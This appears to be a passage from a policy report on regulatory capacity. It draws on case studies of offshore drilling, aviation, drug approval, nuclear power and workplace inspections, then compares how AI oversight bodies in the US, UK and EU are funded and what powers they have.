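Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final budget left it out. Congress had also commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study the scientific advice Congress receives. The study recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office for a science adviser. It did not evaluate a revived OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO instead. In 2019 GAO opened a new science and technology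 office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Congress had closed OTA to save about $22 million a year, then spent more than twenty years rebuilding the capacity it lost. Nobody can show what harm OTA might have prevented in that time.

### Too few inspectors in deep water

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The well belonged to BP, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated it. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate, and it published its report, *Deep Water*, in 2011.

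Drilling in the Gulf moved into much deeper water after the government created MMS in 1982. Wells in more than 1,000 feet of water produced less than a tenth of the Gulf's oil in 1990 and about 80 per cent in 2009. These wells were harder to drill and much harder to repair. Yet the MMS budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were expanding in deep water. By 2010 MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, about twelve times as many facilities per inspector as on the Pacific coast, where five inspectors covered 23.

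The inspectors also knew too little about the equipment. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said they had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010). In an Interior Department survey, almost half of the inspectors said they had not had enough training. Some relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting.

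More inspectors alone might not have prevented the blowout, because MMS had not written the rules those inspectors would have needed. Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to check that the cement keeps oil and gas out. The Deepwater Horizon crew misread this test, which was a major cause of the disaster. In its section on regulatory failures, the commission notes that MMS did not require the test, had no procedure for it, and had no detailed rules for testing the cement. A regulator needs experts to write such rules long before an inspector visits a rig.

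MMS also collected the government's income from oil and gas, which was more than $20 billion in 2008, so officials had a strong reason to keep drilling going. The commission wrote, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". MMS had a dual mandate like the AEC's, with an even more direct financial interest. The commission also blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting stronger oversight or failing to support the funding for it.

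The lack of staff mattered again after the blowout. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that MMS had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP's attempts to stop the leak. One of them compared the job to standing in a hurricane. According to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, the department broke up MMS that year and gave revenue collection to a separate office.

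### When the manufacturer checks its own aircraft

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. Since the 1950s it has let qualified people in the industry approve some of the work on its behalf. At first these were individuals who answered to the FAA but were paid by the manufacturer. A 2005 rule let a company choose and manage a whole unit of such people itself.

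Delegation saves a lot of public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than anyone. But they depend on the company for their pay and promotion, and the FAA needs staff who know enough to spot what they miss.

These weaknesses became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

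The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the unit's members who replied said they had felt undue pressure. A General Electric whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he faced a similar conflict, because he had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass the tests.

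In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found that extensive delegation is not inherently unsafe if the FAA stays properly involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's plan for checking it was adequate. The panel's conclusion seems right, because a regulator needs good engineers to identify the riskiest parts, which it can then check itself while delegating the rest.

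In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new member of a company's unit and allowed fines for managers who interfere with a member's work. Before delegating approval of a critical system, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) had set out similar aims, including more staff and technical expertise for the FAA.

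The 2020 reforms have had mixed results so far. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference less likely, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board later criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight of the factory. The failure was in building the aircraft, not in approving its design, so it doesn't show that the reforms failed, but it suggests that they were too narrow. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

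### Why the expertise drains away

Private firms can usually pay engineers more than governments can. The gap tends to widen when an industry booms, which is also when its regulator has the most work. GAO reported in 2014 that the Interior Department struggled to hire and keep oil and gas specialists because industry paid more and hired faster. The institutes that test AI models compete for staff with even richer employers.

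Years without accidents then make the shortage look harmless. No passenger on an American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that pressed the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers, and the first 737 MAX crashed 24 days after the President signed it. The FAA had approved the aircraft the year before, so the law did not cause the crash. But the law shows how a good safety record can persuade legislators that they need fewer public experts, even though those experts may have helped produce it. The Deepwater Horizon commission found the same false sense of security among offshore drillers and their regulator.

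In such years a legislature may leave a budget flat while the industry grows, as happened with nuclear safeguards and offshore drilling. Staff then have less time for each case and hand more of the work to the firms. This probably also leaves the next generation of regulators less skilled, because an engineer who only reviews a manufacturer's paperwork gets little practice in judging a design.

Political hostility removes expert staff much faster. OTA's staff lost their jobs within months, although the agency's budget had grown for most of two decades. Industry fees do not fully protect staff either. In spring 2025 the US government announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but they depend on other staff to do their work.

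### Pay, tours of duty and long-term funding

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. From 2012 Congress let the Interior Department pay some oil and gas specialists up to 25 per cent more than the normal rate. GAO found in 2016 that the department had not properly evaluated whether its pay measures worked. Any effect is also hard to isolate because oil prices began falling in 2014, which made industry jobs scarcer.

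The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, had a similar experience. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000. In 2002 Congress allowed it to match the banking regulators' higher pay, and turnover fell. But the dot-com boom had just ended, so some staff would have stayed anyway. Special pay probably helps governments keep staff, especially mid-career staff who like the work, but few governments could match what a booming industry offers its best engineers.

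In a tour of duty, a government hires a specialist from industry or a university for a few years, expecting them to bring recent knowledge and then leave. The IAEA similarly limits its professional staff to seven years in normal cases. This spreads the jobs among member countries and brings in people with current skills, but GAO warned in 2005 that the agency's staffing rules made it harder to keep experienced inspectors. An inspector may have to leave after spending years learning what a normal plant looks like. People on short tours may also hope to work for the firms they oversee, which increases the risk of regulatory capture. Tours therefore suit technical projects better than the permanent core of an inspectorate.

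Long-term funding had its best result in health physics, where the AEC paid for training for more than two decades, but the benefits did not last indefinitely. American universities awarded 188 degrees in health physics in 2012 and 79 in 2022, according to ORISE, the federal institute that surveys them. Six universities had closed their programmes or were closing them, including the University of Tennessee, near Oak Ridge. Some universities did not report figures, so the true fall may be a little smaller. The programmes that reported on their graduates' plans had no graduates still looking for work, which suggests that too few students are entering the field to fill the available jobs.

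Congress had already tried to prevent this. From 2009 it again paid for nuclear scholarships and university courses, partly through the NRC. Students who take the NRC's money must work in the nuclear field for six months for each year of support, but the job can be at a private company. Despite this funding, the number of health physics degrees counted by ORISE fell from 169 in 2009 to 79 in 2022. Students in the 2010s could see reactors closing, whereas the AEC's fellows had joined a growing industry whose largest employer wanted them.

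## Does more oversight reduce harm, and when does it cost more than it saves?

Training and keeping expert staff is worth the money only if their work prevents harm, which case histories can rarely show. Steamboats became safer after inspectors arrived, but boilermakers were also learning their trade, so we can't know how much of the improvement came from inspection. Some modern regulators have chosen which firms to inspect by lottery, which is much closer to an experiment.

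### Workplace inspections by lottery

Inspectors usually go where someone has just been hurt, so inspected firms look more dangerous than others. Their injuries often fall afterwards even if the inspection had no effect, because a very bad year is seldom followed by another. This makes the effect of inspections hard to measure. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some firms in dangerous industries to inspect.

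Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms, pairing firms in the same industry and region with similar numbers of workers. They measured how injuries changed at the inspected firms and subtracted the change at the uninspected ones. They counted workers' compensation claims instead of injuries in the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make a firm keep fuller logs, which makes injuries seem to rise.

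Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. He found no sign of lost jobs. The best estimate was a 2.7 per cent rise in employment, within a range from a 0.5 per cent fall to a 5.8 per cent rise. The range for sales was much wider, from an 8 per cent fall to a 9 per cent rise, so some loss of business is still possible.

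Levine called the design a randomised trial, but reviewers for the Department of Labor's evidence website disagreed and rated the evidence "moderate". The agency had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to pick the comparison firms themselves. The objection is fair, though injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections.

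A larger study of the federal agency, OSHA, had a proper control group. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of them. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that an inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 4 per cent over four years, or about 0.8 injuries per workplace. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100, just above the usual cutoff of 5. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one such injury cost the agency roughly $4,250, not counting what the firms spent. The study again found no effect on firms' sales, employment or survival.

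The same researchers later published a higher estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a reduction of 9 per cent, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, over five years. The earlier estimate may be lower partly because OSHA inspected 24 per cent of the control group within three years and the estimate does not correct for this. The researchers also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

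Opponents of OSHA argue that financial incentives work better than inspectors. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cites an estimate that workers' compensation insurance reduces workplace deaths by 22 per cent, because premiums depend on a firm's safety record. This effect may well be larger than that of inspections, but most employers buy the insurance because state laws require it. Ogburn studied the late arrival of those same laws.

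### Pollution inspections and fines

Extra inspections achieved much less in an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Esther Duflo and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a random half of 960 plants. Those plants complied only slightly more often. The extra visits went to random plants, whereas the regulator's staff already had a good idea of which plants to suspect. The researchers estimated that a visit chosen by the staff reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

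Plants in Gujarat had been hiring private auditors to measure their pollution, and many readings came out just below the legal limit. In an earlier experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors by lot to a random group of these plants, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had the same conflict of interest, and the experiment suggests that paying them differently would have made their inspections more honest.

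Fines can also influence firms that are not fined. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds the following year, and almost all of the drop came from the regulator's reputation for being willing to fine. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. Regulators do not fine mills at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment, but it fits the crane example, in which makers ignored an inspectorate that could only give advice.

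### What the studies miss about disasters

None of these studies can show whether inspection prevents rare disasters. Suppose a type of plant explodes once in 10,000 years of operation. The 409 inspected firms in California were followed for five years, or about 2,000 plant-years, in which we would expect 0.2 explosions. The federal study covered about 53,000 plant-years, enough for about five explosions across its two groups. These numbers are too small to show whether inspections halve the risk of an explosion or leave it unchanged. The pollution studies measured routine discharges, not sudden accidents such as the failure of a tank of toxic chemicals.

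Everyday injuries can fall without a disaster becoming less likely. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, company executives were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The Center for Progressive Reform warns that an agency that targets inspections by injury rates misses firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet caused serious harm. Better targeting of the kind Johnson and colleagues propose could make this problem worse if it drew inspectors away from a plant with few injuries but a small chance of a very large accident.

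A study of American savings banks provides good evidence that losing experienced supervisors can lead to large losses years later. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff refused to go. The sudden shortage of supervisors had nothing to do with how risky the banks were, so John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) used it to study the effect of weaker supervision. Savings banks in that district took more risk than others, and more of them later failed at great cost. Oil prices collapsed in 1986 and hurt the same states, so the exact number of failures due to the missing staff is uncertain.

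### Peltzman and the drug lag

Oversight can also do harm that goes unnoticed, because people don't know they would have benefited from a product that never reached the market. The 1962 drug law is the best-known example. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the law had greatly reduced the number of new medicines without making them better on average.

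He began by estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. In his model, companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, and each year they close part of the gap between that number and what already exists:

new drugs in a year = k × (drugs wanted − drugs already introduced)

The number of new drugs wanted depended on how many prescriptions pharmacies sold and how much people spent on doctors. Using data from 1948 to 1962, Peltzman estimated that k was about two-thirds. When he put later figures for prescriptions and spending into the equation, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, nearly the same as before, but the actual number was far lower.

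| Years | New drugs a year (average) |
|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39.0 |
| 1955–1958 | 42.0 |
| 1959–1962 | 43.5 |
| 1963–1966 | 17.0 |
| 1967–1970 | 15.3 |

A comparison with Britain provides a rough check. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as came out in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Having fewer new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this by comparing demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. If advertising had misled doctors, they would have prescribed less of a drug after gaining experience with it. Demand hardly changed, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little on bad drugs before 1962. He put the law's yearly benefit at about $100 million and its yearly costs at $300 million to $400 million for lost drugs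 and information, plus $50 million for weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases.

The FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. The number had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law, but Peltzman's model already accounted for that fall. The agency also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective and that an unpublished version of it showed a significant change.

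His test of quality is the weakest part of the argument. It is valid only if doctors find out when a drug does not work, but many patients recover anyway, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and stay satisfied with it. The 1962 law also led to a review of older drugs, which the National Academy of Sciences carried out for the FDA. By 1984 the agency had reached decisions on more than 3,400 products and found over 1,000 of them ineffective. Some of these probably sold little, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that there had been almost no waste.

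The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more detailed case by comparing the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He concluded that Americans had lost more from the delays than they had gained in safety. In 1973 FDA officials told the Senate that Americans lacked no valuable drug, but the following year the head of the agency's drug bureau withdrew such statements. A list of delayed drugs will usually include harmful ones as well as ones that patients needed. Practolol, a heart disease drug, was one of the British drugs that critics had wanted. British doctors later found that it could damage patients' eyes, sometimes blinding them, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

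The 1962 law is also less closely connected than people often assume to thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, and the Cato Institute (2024) repeats an expert view that the new testing rules would not have stopped it. But doctors had already given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans in loosely supervised trials, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. One part of the 1962 law addressed that problem by requiring companies to submit a plan before they tested a drug on people.

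### Why reactors became expensive

The possible losses from overregulation are larger in nuclear power. From the late 1960s, the cost of building reactors in the United States kept rising, and utilities cancelled about 120 orders. Researchers still disagree about how much regulation contributed to the rising costs and the cancellations.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. Costs rose far faster in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. A Breakthrough Institute summary under the same title lists regulatory stability as one cause of lower costs, along with standard designs, several reactors on one site and a single company in charge. The study does not estimate how much each cause contributed.

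Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that these figures leave out interest, which matters greatly when a plant takes ten years to build. They calculated that interest and some omitted engineering costs raise the French total from €73 billion to €106 billion. The South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Koomey and his co-authors agreed that Three Mile Island led to costly new rules, but noted that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident.

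*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks American construction costs into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987 the cost of one standard type of plant rose sharply, and indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 per cent of the rise. Extra concrete and steel explain less of the rise. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports faster technological progress, cites a 1980 estimate that the amount of material in a plant had grown by only 25 to 50 per cent since the early 1970s.

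Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and checks that directly slowed work on site. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and new designs, which had several aims including safety. Most of the rest came from declining productivity that no rule directly required. In one set of interviews, construction workers were idle or unproductive for 75 per cent of their hours, mainly because of poor scheduling, overcrowding and missing tools and materials.

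Regulation probably caused more than 30 per cent of the rise in reactor costs for American plants of the 1970s and 1980s, but no study has measured the share. The direct cost of a containment building was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. Regulation could also have raised costs indirectly, for instance when a new rule forced engineers to redesign a half-built plant and left crews waiting for the drawings.

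No one has also established how much the extra spending improved safety. Some rules came from real accidents, as a Cato Institute article on carbon taxes acknowledges. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned through the control cables, and stricter fire rules followed.

### Deaths from the coal burned instead

If regulation did stop reactors, smoke from the coal plants that ran in their place killed people. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths this way. The paper does not show a calculation, but a rough one is possible.

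Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European power plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) from coal, about 3 from gas and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, which would save nearly 200 lives a year if it replaced coal and a little over 20 if it replaced gas.

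At that rate, 35 reactors that replaced coal for 30 years would have saved about 200,000 lives. Utilities cancelled more than three times as many American reactor orders, so Winter and Bullock's claim is plausible. But it holds only if regulation was the deciding factor for all 35. Many utilities cancelled because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and in those cases the alternative to a reactor was often no new plant.

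Even with a generous allowance for such cases, the deaths from coal are likely to exceed those that the stricter American rules prevented, unless the rules prevented an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Regulators had little reason to make this comparison, because the NRC is responsible for reactor accidents and another agency is responsible for deaths from coal plants.

### Rules that fixed on the wrong thing

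Some laws fail because legislators write a detail of current technology into them. Parliament wrote Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 for steam traction engines, which were heavy, damaged roads and frightened horses. The Act set a speed limit of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Because it covered any road vehicle not pulled by an animal, the light petrol cars that appeared in the 1890s also had to move at walking pace. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878 but kept the low speed limits for light vehicles until 1896.

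The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, by contrast, covered too little. Record companies feared that people would use digital tape to make perfect copies of albums. The Act required digital recorders to block copies of copies, and put a royalty on the machines and blank tapes. It applied only to devices made mainly for copying music, so it excluded personal computers. Winter and Bullock note that computers made the law mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that an early MP3 player fell outside the Act because it copied music from a computer.

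California came close to a similar mistake with AI. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and equipment, but the bill's cost threshold would still not have covered the model, and only a new law could have changed the threshold.

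### Too much capacity, or too little?

A regulator's capacity is different from the stringency of its rules, which is how much they demand of firms. A government can have a large, expert agency that enforces light rules, or a few officials with the power to delay everything. The failures above are often taken as an argument against paying for more regulators, but that confuses capacity with stringency.

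Internal bottlenecks caused some of the FDA's delays in the late 1960s. Its staff told Seidman that one official could block any new heart drug, distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers then removed the bottlenecks, and in 1974 even Wardell testified that the FDA had improved markedly, although Congress had not changed the law. After 1992, user fees paid for more reviewers and helped to shorten reviews further, again without lowering the standard of proof. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that more generic drugs reached the market, at lower prices, after Congress renewed a similar fee programme in 2017 and barriers to entry fell.

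More capacity would not have removed all of the drug lag, because the law also required much more evidence than before. One company's application for a new drug ran to 430 pages in 1958, and another, ten years later, ran to about 72,000. Officials also had a reason to be slow. An FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency approved and none on a drug it failed to approve. Extra reviewers who face the same one-sided criticism may ask for more studies.

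In nuclear power, too little regulatory capacity early on contributed to excessive costs later. The AEC licensed large reactors with few reviewers and little research on emergency cooling, then changed its requirements after companies had begun to build. Better research in the early 1960s could have produced stricter rules before construction, when they were cheap to follow. But a better-staffed regulator also slowed construction with its on-site checks. No expert agency had the power to redefine what the two old laws on locomotives and home recording covered, so mistakes remained until a legislature found time to fix them.

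Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should build capacity first and hold back on strict rules. They add that a government without expertise may panic and regulate harshly when a danger becomes obvious. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission partly supports this, though a regulator with staff but no binding rules can end up like the Minerals Management Service before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

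Recent changes at the NRC affect its capacity and stringency differently. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, but it also let the NRC hire specialists faster and pay them more. In December 2025, NRC staff finished the safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule.

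The executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. It also called for job cuts but allowed licensing staff to grow. It reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts whose role Senator Anderson had written into law, to the legal minimum. After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission had criticised the NRC for giving licensing the same priority.

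## What is being spent and proposed for governing AI?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges about $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Two of those fees would cover all the money Congress gives the federal office that tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The office is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

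### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million.

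Developers submit their models to CAISSI voluntarily, and nobody has to act on the results. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's AI models Mythos and Fable. CAISSI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the president's advisers and several business leaders had far more influence on the decision.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

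In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the White House now receives informal reports from the centre's staff. Critics fear that politicians will soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

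### Money that Congress has not yet voted

No statute protects CAISI, so an administration can reshape it at will. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorisation doesn't provide the money, so the centre would get nothing extra until Congress passed a separate appropriations bill to fund it.

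Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer also cites a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. The Institute for Progress proposed $84 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that CAISI could use more resources, especially to recruit experts for tours of duty.

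With this much agreement, the delay has more to do with how Congress works than with opposition to the centre. Obernolte's larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million but also overridden many state AI laws. Most Democrats found the override too broad, which nearly ended the draft's chances in this Congress.

Fiscal 2027 funding has not passed either. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. A stopgap law keeps the government open until 11 December, largely at 2026 spending levels, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reports that one senator on the appropriations committee expects another stopgap to last until February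 or March. CAISSI would then start its fourth year at about $10 million. Obernolte's bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless both chambers pass it first.

The administration has proposed spending more on AI at NIST while cutting the institute's overall budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise its AI spending from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 posts to the existing 93. CAISI is only one part of that programme. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, with about two-thirds of the cut coming from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. The Senate's draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

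### Britain and the European Union

The British government started what became the AI Security Institute (AISI) with £100 million in 2023. The institute's budget has since been about £66 million a year, or roughly $85 million.

Sources disagree about how much larger the British budget is than the American one. ABC News puts it at about eight times as large, Transformer at almost six times, and Winter and Bullock at roughly ten. Most of the difference comes from whether the American loan is counted. Dividing $85 million by CAISSI's regular $10 million gives 8.5, while dividing it by $15 million, which includes the loan, gives 5.7. Ten looks like a generous rounding of 8.5. Eight is the best guide to regular funding, since the loan runs out after two years.

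AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff. OpenAI and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This is weak evidence that British funding has led to better testing, because the companies chose what to include and CAISSI may have reported its findings privately. AISI cannot order a developer to fix anything, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so its findings can reach people who can act.

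The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models and, from August 2026, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The office is part of the European Commission, so its spending is hard to separate from the Commission's. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. Winter and Bullock write that the office struggles to hire highly qualified people because companies pay far more, recruitment is slow, and it faces political pressure to hire proportionally from every member state.

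| Body | Regular yearly budget | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Up to $10 million | None; testing is voluntary |
| AISI (UK) | About £66 million | None; testing is voluntary |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

### One dollar in 72,500

Comparisons between governance and development often start from the companies' capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported. CAISSI's share is:

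$10 million ÷ $725 billion = 0.0000138, or about 0.0014 per cent

That is one dollar for every $72,500. The same calculation for the larger sums gives:

| Yearly sum | Whose figure | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, for CAISSI in 2026 | 0.0014% |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 0.0028% |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress | 0.012% |
| About $85 million | Britain, for AISI | 0.012% |
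| $100 million | Obernolte | 0.014% |

Capital spending is a poor measure of what CAISSI has to oversee. It pays for chips, buildings and power equipment that will last for years, and much of that equipment runs ordinary cloud services or existing models for customers. If Microsoft builds a second data centre to serve the same model to more customers, CAISSI's testers have hardly any more work. Capital spending also leaves out researchers' pay. The total covers four companies' spending worldwide, while CAISSI is a single American office.

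It would be fairer to compare CAISSI's funding with what frontier developers spend on research and development, including computing power for training and experiments. Companies disclose only part of this spending. Even if it were only a tenth of the four firms' capital spending, CAISSI's funding would equal about 0.014 per cent of the research and development total.

The gap looks smaller if only public money is counted. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) describes federal commitments to using AI in science. CAISI's $10 million is 0.2 per cent of $5 billion, or about 1 per cent of a year's share if the commitments run for five years. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission spent 3.8 per cent of its civilian reactor budget on regulation, which Congress later judged it to have neglected.

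None of these ratios can show how much funding would be enough. That depends on how many models need testing, how long each test takes and what it costs to hire people who can do the work.

### A third of the research budget

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about twenty other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A later version in *Science* estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

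This is a set-aside like ELSI's 5 per cent, but more than six times as large, and most of it would come from private companies. If the developers' research budgets came to $72.5 billion, a third would be about $24 billion a year, or more than 2,000 times CAISSI's appropriation. The one-third figure was based on a judgement that making AI safe deserves effort on the same scale as making it more capable, not on a calculation of need.

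The proposal would mainly pay for knowledge and would not give a regulator staff or powers. To enforce the one-third share, a government would also have to decide which work counts toward it. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could reach the share partly by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

### A stronger public centre

Other proposals would put the money into public institutions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has called for a national centre for AI reliability and security to expand on CAISI's work. A programme manager there told ABC News that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts who could serve the public.

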